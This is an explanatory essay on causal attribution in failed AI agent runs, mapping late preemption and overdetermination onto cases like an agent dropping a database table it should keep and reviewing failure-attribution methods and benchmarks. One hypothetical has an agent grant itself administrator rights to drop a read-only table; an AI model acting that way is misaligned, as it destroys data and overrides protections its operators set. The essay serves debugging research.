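# Late preemption and overdetermination among the actions of a single agent run

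## How one failed run can contain two sufficient errors

Late preemption and overdetermination are terms from the philosophy of causation for cases where an outcome had more than one sufficient cause. In late preemption, one cause produces the outcome just before another would have, as when a rock breaks a bottle that a second rock was about to break. In overdetermination, both causes produce it, as when two bullets strike the same victim at the same moment. The outcome would still have happened if either cause had been missing, so the usual test of asking what would have happened without a given cause identifies neither.

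Software agents get into the same situations. An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result before choosing the next. An agent can make several mistakes during a long task, and two mistakes in one attempt can each be enough to make it fail. Anyone who wants to repair the agent, or train it on its errors, has to work out how the two mistakes relate to the failure and to each other.

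### Runs, equations and interventions

A run, or trajectory, is the ordered record of one agent's actions and the observations that followed them. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing failed agents, uses a checker at the end of the run, a program that compares the environment's final state with the task's intended effects and returns 0 or 1. Below, F denotes the result, with F = 1 for failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), a paper on failures in multi-agent systems, uses the same convention.

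A failure can become visible some steps after the action that led to it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses separate terms for the step where the bad outcome becomes observable, for instance in a wrong final answer, and the step whose correction would have changed the outcome.

To say which action did what, one needs a description of what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. A structural equation model is such a description. It consists of a set of variables, in the simplest case with the values 1 (yes) and 0 (no), and an equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain the idea with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match can start:

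fire = lightning or match

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, where the right side sets the left side but not the reverse. If the forest catches fire for some third reason, it does not follow that lightning struck.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing the variable's own equation with that value, leaving all the other equations alone and recomputing what follows. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, uses this procedure to decide whether any statement about what would have happened is true. "If X had been 0, Y would have been 1" is true in a model exactly when Y equals 1 after we replace the equation for X with X = 0. Events before X keep their values, because the only equation that tied X to its causes is gone.

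The fire equation holds even when there is no storm, no arsonist and no fire. Only the values of the variables describe what happened in a particular case. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the modeller has some choice about which variables to include, but once the modeller has chosen, the world determines which equations are correct. Two competent people can therefore write different models of the same run, and much depends on what they leave out.

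Researchers can actually carry out interventions on agents. *ReplayRCA* re-executes the recorded actions to rebuild the environment as it was just before a given step, confirms that every observation matches the original byte for byte, substitutes a different action, and lets the same agent continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explicitly treats a run as a structural causal model and lets the user force an action, replace an observation or edit the history, after which the agent makes all later decisions afresh.

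When an agent is replayed, it may do something new at every later step. In a model worked out on paper, a later action stays the same unless an equation makes it depend on what was changed. The two procedures agree when the later action did not respond to the earlier one. The two cases below therefore assume that the agent would have taken each of the two actions whatever it had done at the other step.

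### The deletion case and the report case

An agent is tidying a database that contains a table it ought to keep. At step 3 it schedules a job that will delete this table at step 10. At step 7 it drops the table itself, with a direct command. The job starts on time at step 10 and finds nothing to delete. At step 12 the checker looks for the table, and the run fails. This is the deletion case. Its model has five variables:

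- A3 = 1 if the agent schedules the job at step 3;
- B7 = 1 if the agent issues the drop command at step 7;
- D7 = 1 if that command deletes the table;
- D10 = 1 if the scheduled job deletes the table;
- F = 1 if the table is gone and the run fails.

The values of A3 and B7 come from outside the model. The other three variables have equations:

- D7 = B7
- D10 = A3 and not D7
- F = D7 or D10

D7 and D10 are process variables, which represent events between an action and the failure. The second equation includes "not D7" because a job can delete only a table that still exists. In the actual run, A3 and B7 are both 1, so D7 is 1, D10 is 0 and F is 1.

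Setting B7 to 0 removes the command at step 7. D7 then becomes 0, the job at step 10 finds its table, D10 becomes 1, and the run still fails. If A3 is set to 0 instead, D7 stays at 1 and the run fails just as it did before. The table survives only if both A3 and B7 are 0.

In the report case an agent compiles a sales report. It uses the wrong currency at step 4 (C4 = 1) and the wrong date range at step 9 (E9 = 1). Both mistakes are in the finished report, and either one alone would have got it rejected. One equation is enough:

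- F = C4 or E9

The errors in each of these runs are redundant because each was sufficient for the failure, given the rest of the run. Errors can instead be joint causes. Suppose an agent drops a table and has also switched off the backups, and the data would have survived if it had done only one of these things. The equation is then F = "table dropped" and "backups off". Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the same contrast with a second forest, which ignites only if there is both lightning and a match. Correcting either of two joint causes prevents the failure, whereas redundant errors must both be corrected.

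The log of a single failed run often does not show whether the failure was a case of late preemption or overdetermination, because in both cases it contains two bad actions and a failure. Telling them apart requires knowing how the environment works or replaying the run with one of the actions changed.

### Early preemption, late preemption and symmetric overdetermination

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), he calls causation redundant whenever two potential causes are both present and either alone would have been followed by the effect. In some of these cases the two have an equal claim to be the cause and, as Lewis puts it, "nothing, either obvious or hidden, breaks the tie between them." In others, one clearly caused the effect and the other did not. Lewis calls the first the preempting cause and the second the preempted alternative,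 or backup. For an agent's run, the corresponding terms are preempting step and preempted step.

Some writers use "overdetermination" for every kind of redundancy. Lewis reserves it for cases where neither candidate has a better claim to be a cause, a restriction that the phrase "symmetric overdetermination" makes explicit. The report case is one of these, because both mistakes reached the finished document and nothing about the run gives either a better claim. Lewis considers such cases poor tests of a theory of causation because people are unsure whether to call each candidate a cause or neither. He does insist that nobody may call one a cause and deny that the other is.

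Preemption can be early or late, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* traces to work Lewis published in 1986. In early preemption, something stops the backup process before the main process has finished. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator; one fires, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, does not shoot. The deletion case would be early preemption if, at step 6, the agent decided to drop the table by hand, canceled the scheduled job, and then issued the command at step 7. The scheduled job, which is the backup, would have been stopped before the table was dropped.

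In late preemption, a backup cause fails only because the effect has already happened. In the standard example, from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's equally accurate throw would have shattered the bottle too, but his rock flies through the space where the bottle used to be.

The deletion case follows this pattern. Nobody cancelled the job, and it ran on schedule. Only the missing table prevented it from succeeding, and the missing table is the failure. On this reading, the failure occurred at step 7, when the table vanished, and became observable at the step 12 check.

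The "late" in late preemption refers to when the backup process stops, not to which of the two actions came later. Lewis came to think "late cutting" was the better name. In the rock story, the preempting throw is usually the earlier one, but late preemption doesn't require that. In Hitchcock's example, two poisoners both put poison in the coffee that a victim drinks at noon. One poison kills within an hour and the other takes between one and two hours, so the faster poison preempts the slower one regardless of which poisoner acted first. In the deletion case, unlike Suzy and Billy's, the preempting action is the later one, at step 7, and the preempted action is the earlier one, at step 3.

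Small changes in an agent's surroundings can move a run from one category to another, even if the agent's actions stay exactly the same. The report case is symmetric only if the checker compares the whole report with what it should contain. If the checker read the currency first and stopped at the first mismatch, it would reject the report before reaching the date range, and the case would be late preemption, with step 4 as the preempting step.

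Philosophers dispute whether these three kinds are the only ones. Lewis, following Jonathan Schaffer, accepted a fourth, called "trumping". In one example, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same instant, and the soldiers obey the major because he is the senior officer. On this view the major's order caused the advance, although nothing need have interrupted the process started by the sergeant's order. Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, replies that such cases are either early preemption or overdetermination, and concludes that the boundary between preemption and overdetermination needs redrawing. An agent might produce a similar case by writing the same wrong setting into two configuration files, one of which takes precedence. The deletion and report cases avoid the dispute because a process clearly stopped short in the deletion case, and no rule gives either error precedence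 in the report case.

### Two processes with one outcome table

An outcome table lists the final result for every combination of the candidate actions and leaves out how the result came about. For the deletion case it helps to write the process variables in as well, between the actions and the result:

| A3 (schedules job) | B7 (drops table) | D7 | D10 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
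| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The report case has only the two errors and the result:

| C4 (wrong currency) | E9 (wrong dates) | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the columns for D7 and D10, the two tables are the same. This follows from the equations. Substituting the first two equations of the deletion case into the third gives F = B7 or (A3 and not B7), which simplifies to F = A3 or B7, the same equation as in the report case but with different letters.

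A method whose only input is the outcome table therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. It also cannot rank step 7 above step 3, because swapping the two action columns leaves the table unchanged. A team could replay the deletion case with every combination of the two actions, record each pass or fail correctly, and still have no information about which action performed the deletion.

Halpern and Hitchcock make this point about Suzy and Billy. A model with three variables, one for each throw and one for the bottle, does not distinguish a tie from a case in which Suzy's rock hits first. They add a variable for each rock's hitting the bottle, and their equations match the deletion case term by term: Suzy's throw corresponds to B7, her hit to D7, Billy's throw to A3 and his hit to D10. They conclude more generally that anyone who claims that one event preempted another needs a variable that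 would have had a different value if the other event had been the cause. In a murder trial, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered the body. In the deletion case it is D10, and the evidence for its value is whatever the job wrote to its log at step 10 when it found no table.

Adding detail to a model does not always reveal a preemption. We can add process variables to the report case too, one for the wrong currency in the delivered file and one for the wrong dates. Each lies on the path from its own error to the rejection, so the model still has two separate paths. In the deletion case, the added variables create a third path, from B7 through D7 and D10 to F, along which the drop command blocks the job. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that extra variables change the verdict on what caused what only when they alter the pattern of paths in this way, though in 2011 they knew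 of no complete mathematical account of when verdicts stay the same.

Hitchcock also observes that a single yes-or-no variable for the victim's death would make late preemption look exactly like overdetermination. He enriches the model differently, replacing that variable with two, one for whether the victim is dead at one o'clock and one for whether he is dead at two. In the deletion case, the two variables would be whether the table is missing after step 8 and whether it is missing after step 11. Only the drop command affects whether the table is missing after step 8.

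### Definitions that leave the theory of causation open

So far the difference between preemption and overdetermination has rested on examples about which most people agree. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives formal definitions that do not presuppose any one theory of causation. They have a slot for the theory. One fills the slot with any rule that takes a model and an outcome and returns the variables that count as causes, and the following labels result:

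- An overdetermining cause is a variable that the theory counts as a cause, although changing it alone would not have changed the outcome.
- A putative cause is a variable on whose actual value the outcome would depend if one altered some of the causes that the theory recognises and held some of the other variables at their actual values.
- A preempted cause is a putative cause that the theory does not count as a cause.

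Under a theory that counts B7 and D7, but not A3, as causes of the failure in the deletion case, step 7 is an overdetermining cause, because changing it alone would not have saved the run. Step 3 is a putative cause, because the failure depends on A3 when B7 is set to 0. It is a preempted one, because the theory does not count it as a cause. Dyrkolbotn's "overdetermining" is therefore broader than Lewis's "overdetermination", because it also covers the preempting step in a case of preemption.

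The labels are only as good as the theory of causation used in the definitions. If a theory counts neither action as a cause, step 7 is oddly labeled the preempted cause, because the failure depends on B7 when D10 is held at its actual value of 0. The definitions allow theories to be compared in a common vocabulary, but they do not establish which theory is correct.

Dyrkolbotn constrains the choice with a "principle of presumption", under which preemption requires proof. A theory may call a candidate cause preempted only if, in every permitted scenario where that candidate would have made the difference, some variable that is not itself a cause differs from its actual value. The deletion case meets this condition because D10 is 0 in the actual run and 1 in every permitted scenario where step 3 would have made the difference. In the report case, a theory that called the currency error the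 cause and the date error preempted would fail, because correcting the currency changes no variable that could serve as proof.

Dyrkolbotn argues that prominent theories break this principle, including the two later versions of Halpern and Pearl's structural-equation definition. In his main example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one, and each could have given less or none. The latest version does not count Jane as a cause of Bob's death, even though the model contains no sign that anything blocked her poison.

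## The but-for test and the search for one decisive step

Under the but-for test, an action caused a failure if the failure would not have occurred without it. Applying the test to a run means replacing the action with a correct one and working out or observing whether the failure still occurs. In the notation used above, an action X with the value 1 is a but-for cause of F = 1 if setting X to 0 changes F to 0.

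The but-for test needs only the outcome table, so people with different theories of causation can agree on its results. American courts use it as the default test of factual causation in negligence cases, where a plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The test is also useful to whoever maintains an agent, because each but-for cause identifies a change that would have prevented the run's failure.

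Many failures are simple enough for the but-for test. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several cooperating agents had to count the films that two rankings share. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, another agent left that film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. A correct comparison at step 16 would have led to the right answer, so step 16 passes the test. Human annotators had blamed the same step.

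### Single steps and sets of steps

Redundant errors are harder for the but-for test to handle. In both the deletion case and the report case, correcting only one of the two errors would not have prevented the failure, so none of the four errors is a but-for cause. If the test were a complete account of causation, nothing the agent did would have caused either failure. That is hard to accept, because in each case the agent made two serious mistakes and would have succeeded without them.

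The usual remedy is to apply the test to sets of actions. A set of steps is a minimal repair set if correcting all of them makes the run succeed and correcting any smaller part of the set does not. Without the second condition, steps 3 and 7 plus a harmless step 5 would also qualify.

The only minimal repair set is {3, 7} in the deletion case and {4, 9} in the report case. This is much better than no answer, since a developer can see from it that one fix will not be enough. But the two sets have the same form because the two outcome tables are the same, and {3, 7} doesn't show which step deleted the table.

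### Two fires and one house

Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, makes an exception to its default but-for test for such cases. In the standard example, two people negligently start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the loss, and the owner would get nothing from either of them. Under section 27 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, each of several acts is a factual cause of the harm if each would have been a factual cause of it at the same time had the others not occurred. The report case fits this rule well. Either mistake alone would have led to the same rejection at the same check, so both are factual causes of the rejection.

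The reference to time matters for the deletion case. If one fire destroys the house before another reaches it, the law treats only the first fire as a cause, even if the second would have burned the house an hour later. By analogy, the drop command caused the loss of the table and the scheduled job did not. Lawyers therefore distinguish preemption from overdetermination by which fire arrived and when, but an outcome table does not record this. The exception also prevents two wrongdoers from each escaping liability by arguing that the other would have caused the harm anyway, a purpose that debugging does not share.

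### The decisive step

Researchers who study failed agents have adopted the but-for test without the exception. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would turn the run from failure into success. If a run has several, they take the earliest as the principal cause. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, use the same idea in AgentLocate, a method that employs a language model as a judge of failed runs. Both papers concern systems of several cooperating agents, but the definition works step by step and carries over to a single agent. In AgentLocate's version, for a failed run:

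- K = the set of steps t such that the run succeeds if the action at t is replaced with the ideal one
- decisive step = the smallest t in K, whenever K is not empty

Suppose we correct one action in the deletion case and leave everything else unchanged. Correcting step 3 or step 7 alone does not save the table, and without a backup, no ideal action at any later step can restore it. K is therefore empty, and the run has no decisive step. Xia and colleagues allow for this in their definition. Zhang and colleagues define the same set and take its earliest member, but do not provide for an empty set.

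K is less likely to be empty in tasks that end with a written answer. An oracle, meaning a source that always supplies the ideal action, could replace a wrong final answer with the right one, and the run would then succeed however many errors came before. If the agent writes the final document in the last step of the report case, an ideal last step would correct both mistakes, so that step would be decisive. K is empty in the report case only if the last step just passes on what the agent has already written.

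Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs, each labeled with one responsible agent and one decisive step. Their guidelines told annotators to choose a single agent even when no agent had made an obvious mistake, and to choose the one with the most serious mistake when several had erred, although seriousness is not part of the formal definition. A log with two sufficient errors and an empty K would still have received a label, based on which error looked worse.

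AgentLocate's worked example raises a similar doubt. A group of agents must estimate the earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly fails to retrieve the price, and another then continues with an assumed price. Xia and colleagues place the earliest decisive failure at the assumption. But if the ideal action at one of the earlier steps was a successful retrieval, it would have removed the need to assume a price, so that step belongs to K and comes before the assumption.

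Scores on Who&When measure agreement with the single label on each log. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the labelled step in 14.2% of logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted newer models directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 50.8% on the shorter, automatically generated logs and 35.7% on the longer logs from a hand-built system. But when a log contains two errors that were each enough to cause the failure, a model that names the unlabelled one is scored the same as a model that makes a plain mistake.

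### Holding later steps fixed or deciding them again

The definition of K does not specify what happens after the corrected step. One can keep the agent's later actions the same or let the agent decide again. In the deletion case as first described, both approaches give the same result.

Suppose instead that the agent is less consistent. Whenever it reaches step 7 afresh, it drops the table with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it alone. It never thinks to cancel a job that it has already scheduled. The probabilities of rescuing the run are then:

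| Steps corrected | Later steps held fixed | Later steps decided again |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun from step 4) | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Step 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 3 and 7 | 1 | 1 |

With later steps held fixed, no single correction prevents the outcome. If the agent instead chooses its later steps again, correcting step 3 removes the scheduled job and leaves a 60% chance that the agent will not issue the drop command. Correcting step 7 doesn't help in either case, because the job from step 3 is already in place and will run at step 10. Rerunning from step 4 without a correction fails for the same reason.

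So K is empty if later steps are held fixed. If they are rerun instead, and the rerun is lucky, K contains only step 3. Step 3 would then be the decisive step even though the job it scheduled deleted nothing, while the step that actually deleted the table can never qualify.

Rerunning from a corrected step can erase later errors but not earlier ones. This makes earlier errors more likely to enter K for a reason unrelated to how the failure came about, even before anyone applies a rule for preferring the earliest step. In the report case, if the agent corrects the currency at step 4 and then decides again, it may well get the dates right at step 9, but if it corrects only the dates at step 9, the wrong currency is already in the document. Step 4 can therefore enter K and step 9 cannot, although neither error is more decisive than the other.

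The same bias can also produce the right answer by accident. If the agent had dropped the table first and scheduled the pointless job afterwards, correcting the drop and rerunning would sometimes rescue the run, while correcting the job never would. The procedure would then pick the preempting step, but only because it came first.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate repairs to multi-agent systems, warns that regenerating a whole task mixes the effect of a repair with ordinary variation between runs. A successful ending is therefore not sufficient evidence that the repair corrected the original mechanism of failure. The paper recommends preserving the history before the intervention, keeping the change local, and checking the mechanism itself. In the deletion case, the mechanism was the drop command. When the agent succeeds after a correction at step 3, the command is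 missing because the agent chose differently the second time, and the correction did not cause that choice.

There are still good reasons to let an agent decide again after a correction. An action held fixed may no longer make sense. If the agent opens a different file at step 4, for example, an instruction at step 5 to change line 80 of the old file may be impossible to carry out. The figure of 0.6 is also a sound estimate of how often this agent would succeed if it got step 3 right, which is useful in practice. But a fresh rerun cannot establish that step 3 caused the failure that actually occurred.

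It also leaves membership in K to chance. With a single rerun, step 3 enters K 60% of the time. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three different corrections for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them succeeds. If each correction had an independent 0.6 chance of rescuing the run, step 3 would enter K with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If two successes out of three were required, the probability would be about 65%.

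### What the published methods assume

The published methods differ a good deal on how to treat later steps, and most of them never rerun anything.

| Source | Later steps after a correction | Who or what determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | adjusted so that they are correct | human annotators reading the log |
| Xia and colleagues | simulated again with the same agents | a language model reasoning about the log |
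| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | not specified | a language model reasoning about the log and a graph of it |
| Deng and colleagues | continue from the corrected state | a language model reasoning about the log |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | executed again | execution on one of four benchmarks, prediction on the others |
| Li and colleagues | downstream steps executed again | execution |

After correcting a mistake, Zhang and colleagues leave earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this replaces the agent with a faultless one after the correction, rather than holding its later actions fixed or letting it decide again. The first mistake in any run would then be a decisive error, provided that the task was solvable at that point, because every step before it was correct and every step after it would be. Even a harmless slip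 that the agent corrected two steps later would count. This conflicts with the paper's remark that not every mistake in a run leads to failure. One of the paper's three automated methods comes close to the literal reading, since it goes through the log one step at a time and stops as soon as a language model finds an error.

Among the methods that look for single steps, the one by Bonagiri and colleagues comes closest to an actual rerun. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs by changing one step, across benchmarks for arithmetic, coding, question answering and medical browsing. They executed the changed runs only on the coding benchmark; on the others, a model predicted the outcome. They describe the replay both as executing all later steps again and as recomputing only the steps that the change affects. This difference could decide the result in the deletion case, because the drop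 command did not depend on the scheduled job. A replay that recomputed only affected steps would keep the command, and the run would fail.

The 744 runs without a repair did not necessarily contain redundant errors. Redundant errors produce an empty K when later steps are held fixed, but several other things can too. The three proposed corrections may all have been poor, and the paper attributes many of the unrepaired question-answering failures to information that the agent never retrieved.

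### When several steps pass

A run can also have more than one step in K. In the film example, correcting the comparison at step 16 would have produced the right answer, and so would replacing the final count at step 19. Preferring the earliest step is sensible here, because step 19 only repeated an error that step 16 had introduced. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* gives this kind of propagation as the reason a run may have several decisive errors.

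Two of the methods define the decisive step as the earliest one that qualifies but choose it by a different rule. In DeFA, from Deng and colleagues, a language model compares the qualifying steps by how directly each explains the failure and how good the evidence for it is. In CHIEF, the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, the final prompt instructs the model to prefer the step that first makes recovery hard or impossible, "rather than the earliest deviation." The paper also acknowledges that CHIEF looks for a single decisive root cause, in line with the assumption behind Who&When.

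The rules can select different steps when errors are joint causes. Suppose the agent switched off the backups at step 2 and dropped a table at step 5. Correcting either step rescues the run, so K contains both. The earliest is step 2, but the most direct explanation of the missing data is presumably the drop at step 5. Recovery also becomes impossible only at step 5, since the agent could have turned the backups on again at any point before it. Both actions were necessary, and no further fact about the run makes one of these answers correct. The choice between them depends on what the developer wants to know.

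Tie-break rules apply only to steps that are already in K, which limits their use for redundant errors. In the deletion case, K is empty if later steps are held fixed, so there is no tie. If the agent decides again, K contains at most step 3. A tie arises only if Zhang and colleagues' wording is read literally, so that a faultless agent takes over after each correction. After a correction at step 7, such an agent would notice the scheduled job and cancel it before step 10, so steps 3 and 7 would both qualify. Choosing the earliest step would then select step 3, the preempted step. Choosing the most direct cause would select step 7. Choosing the point of no return would also select step 7, because the scheduled job could be cancelled but the drop command could not be undone.

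DeFA's and CHIEF's rules therefore match the intuitive verdict on the deletion case by using facts about the process that the but-for test leaves out. They do not help with the report case, because both mistakes are in the finished document and explain its rejection equally directly, and the agent could have corrected either one at any time before delivery. Only the earliest-step rule produces an answer, step 4, but it breaks Lewis's rule against calling just one of two such errors a cause.

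### Minimal repair families

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, replace the single decisive step with a minimal repair family, the collection of all minimal repair sets up to a chosen size. A set of messages is a repair if replacing them with clean versions leads to success in a large enough share of replays, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a repair. The family {{u, v}} means that u and v must both be repaired, while {{u}, {v}} means that repairing either is enough.

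These descriptions are easy to misread because the conditions for repair reverse the conditions for failure. If both messages need repair, each error alone was sufficient for failure, and the failure was overdetermined. In the equations, the report fails if either the currency or the dates are wrong, so it succeeds only if both are right. If repairing either message is enough, the failure needed both errors, and they were joint causes. Li and colleagues label cases by their repairs, using "Joint-AND" when both messages need fixing and "Alternative-OR" when fixing either is enough. Their introduction also mentions errors that arise only through the joint effect of several messages, which sounds like Joint-AND but fits Alternative-OR.

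Their method, Graph-Constrained Joint Replay (GCJR), uses a graph showing which messages fed into which others. It first discards messages that could not have influenced the failure. It next tests the remaining messages one at a time and keeps those whose repair succeeds. It then tests pairs, skipping any pair that contains a message whose repair succeeded alone, since such a pair could not be minimal.

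Li and colleagues tested the method on 120 small simulated workflows, in which one agent passes work to two others and a fourth combines their results. The workflows fell into four groups of 30:

- one faulty message;
- two faulty messages on separate branches that both needed repair;
- two faulty messages on separate branches where either repair was enough;
- two faulty messages, one of them upstream of the other.

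The method recovered the complete repair family in all 90 workflows without an upstream relation between the errors, which is the case it was designed for. It needed 25.3 replays on average, compared with 56.3 for a search through every single message and every pair. Replaying one message at a time, which is the but-for test for single steps, recovered none of the families in which both messages needed repair, as the definitions predict.

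A smaller experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in all four roles. It had 24 arithmetic cases, eight for each kind of family. Li and colleagues corrupted the number sent by one or both of the middle agents, restored one or more of the original messages, and reran only the last agent. GCJR again recovered every family, with 10 model calls on average instead of 21, and testing single messages again scored 0 where both needed repair. Because only the last agent ran again, restoring one message left the other corruption in place, and no fresh decision could erase it.

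The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues planted the errors themselves and had a clean version of every message, which nobody has for a naturally occurring failure. They also prove that the method finds every minimal repair set among the candidates it considers, as long as replay outcomes are stable, so high scores on suitable cases mainly confirm that the program works as intended. The results also depend on a complete graph. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of its connections, the share of families recovered fell from 100% to 55%. The experiments do establish that testing single steps misses every overdetermined failure of this kind, and that testing pairs finds them with a moderate amount of computation.

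GCJR does not extend to the usual situation within a single run. It returned no answer on any of the 30 workflows in which one error was upstream of the other, because it applies only to pairs of messages in which neither could have influenced the other. Within a single run, the agent can normally see its earlier actions when it chooses the next one, so for almost any two errors, one is upstream of the other. GCJR also requires the two messages to come from different agents, and that requirement alone rules out both the deletion case and the report case.

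One could drop these restrictions and test every pair of steps. A run of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs, so a full search that included single steps and the uncorrected run would take 1,276 replays, or 3,828 with three repeats of each. One would also have to choose again between fixed and fresh decisions. Suppose the agent decides again after each correction and a repair must succeed in at least two thirds of replays, the threshold in the experiment with Qwen. In the deletion case, correcting step 3 alone works 60% of the time and correcting both steps always works. With many replays, step 3 alone falls short of the threshold and the search correctly returns {3, 7}. With three replays, step 3 alone passes about 65% of the time, and the search would then report it as a complete repair and never test the pair.

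## Chains of dependence and the exact timing of the failure

David Lewis revised his definition of causation several times between 1973 and 2000, largely to handle redundant causes. In *Causation* (1973), he starts from the but-for test, under which an event E depends on a separate event C if E would not have happened without C. He then defines C as a cause of E if a chain of events leads from C to E and each event depends on the one before it. A chain may have a single link, so every but-for cause still counts as a cause. Longer chains add further causes, because each event in a chain can depend on the one before it even when E does not depend on C.

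### Chains in early preemption

Take the early-preemption variant of the deletion case, and let P6 = 1 if the agent decides at step 6 to cancel the job and drop the table by hand. Leaving out D7 for brevity, the equations are:

- B7 = P6
- D10 = A3 and not P6
- F = B7 or D10

The failure (F) does not depend on the decision (P6), because without the decision the agent would have left the job alone and the job would have deleted the table. But the command (B7) depends on the decision. The failure in turn depends on the command, because an agent that cancelled the job and then issued no command would have kept the table. This chain makes the decision a cause of the failure. Step 3 has no such chain, since setting A3 to 0 changes neither of the other variables on which F depends.

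The link from B7 to F depends on holding the earlier history fixed when one imagines the command missing. Lewis does this in the longer version of *Causation As Influence*, published in 2004, even if it takes a miracle. He rules out reasoning from an event back to its causes, so one can't argue that without the command there would have been no decision, the agent would not have cancelled the job, and the table would be gone anyway. An intervention on B7 has the same effect, because it leaves P6 at 1.

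Tracing chains of dependence can also identify causes that look wrong. Suppose an agent makes a table read-only at step 2, finds at step 4 that it cannot drop the table, gives itself administrator rights, and drops the table at step 5. The agent took those rights because of the protection, and it could not have dropped the protected table without them. A chain of dependence therefore runs from protecting the table to losing it, so the protection counts as a cause of the loss.

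Lewis illustrates the same pattern with a contest in which Black makes a move, Red counters it, and the countermove wins Red the game. He accepts that Black's move caused Red's victory. He thinks people resist this partly because they confuse what such moves usually cause with what this one caused, and partly because they still expect the effect to depend directly on its cause. He adds that historians trace causal chains in this way. That defence is less persuasive in debugging, where removing the protection would only have let the agent drop the table sooner.

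### Link by link through the deletion case

In the original deletion case, the obvious chain runs from the drop command (B7) to the deletion at step 7 (D7) to the failure (F). The chain could also pass through the job's not deleting anything (D10 = 0), since Lewis allows absences to be causes and effects.

| Proposed link | Change made | Result | Does the link hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| from B7 to D7 | B7 set to 0 | D7 becomes 0 | yes |
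| from D7 to F | D7 set to 0 | D10 becomes 1, F stays 1 | no |
| from D7 to D10 | D7 set to 0 | D10 becomes 1 | yes |
| from D10 to F | D10 set to 1 | F stays 1 | no |

Both routes break at the last link, because the table would have been deleted one way or the other.

Adding more events to the model doesn't complete the chain of dependence. The failure depends on the table's absence at step 11, because the checker would have found the table if it had been present then. But that absence doesn't depend on anything in the chain before step 10, since the job would have made up for any missing link. F would depend on D7 if D10 were held at its actual value of 0, as Hitchcock and Halpern and Pearl do in their definitions, but Lewis lets later events respond to the change in D7.

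Setting A3 to 0 leaves D10 at 0 and changes no other variable, so no chain of dependence starts at step 3 either. Under the 1973 definition, neither action caused the failure, although one of them deleted the table.

Under the definition, the rejection in the report case has no cause either. The currency error carried through to the delivered file, but the rejection did not depend on it, because the dates were wrong too. The same holds for the date error. Andreas and Guenther (2022) illustrate the problem with two neurons that fire together, each enough to excite a third. If either one is removed, the third still fires.

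This result worries Lewis less, because nothing breaks the tie in symmetric cases and people have no firm opinion for a theory to match. He suggests in *Causation As Influence* that if neither error is a cause alone, we can still call the combination a cause. This works if removing the combination means removing both errors completely. The combined cause is then the minimal repair set, which does not distinguish the report case from the deletion case.

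Some philosophers have defended the simple analysis. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), a City University of New York dissertation, calls the debate about how to respond to preemption premature. The prevailing view is less favourable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, forty years of discussion have cast doubt on every simple analysis of this kind.

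### Quasi-dependence

Lewis's repair in his 1986 postscripts to *Causation* starts from the idea that whether one event caused another is determined by the process between them, not by what else was nearby. If Suzy threw in the same way under the same laws but Billy were absent, the shattering would depend on her throw. The process from her throw to the shattering is almost exactly the same with or without Billy, so if it is causal in one case, it should be causal in the other. Lewis called the relation between the throw and the shattering when Billy is present quasi-dependence.

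In the deletion case, the comparison run is one in which the agent drops the table at step 7 but never schedules a job. The failure in that run depends on the drop command, and the process from command to missing table matches the actual one, so step 7 is a cause. No comparison run has a matching process for step 3, because a job that deletes the table on its own does so at step 10, whereas the actual job started and found no table. In the report case, each error has a comparison run in which it is the only error and leads to the same rejection, so both are causes.

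These are the verdicts most people would want. A developer could produce the comparison runs by replaying each error without the other, provided the later actions stay the same. The developer would have to compare the records of the events leading to the failure, because the final results would match for step 3 as well.

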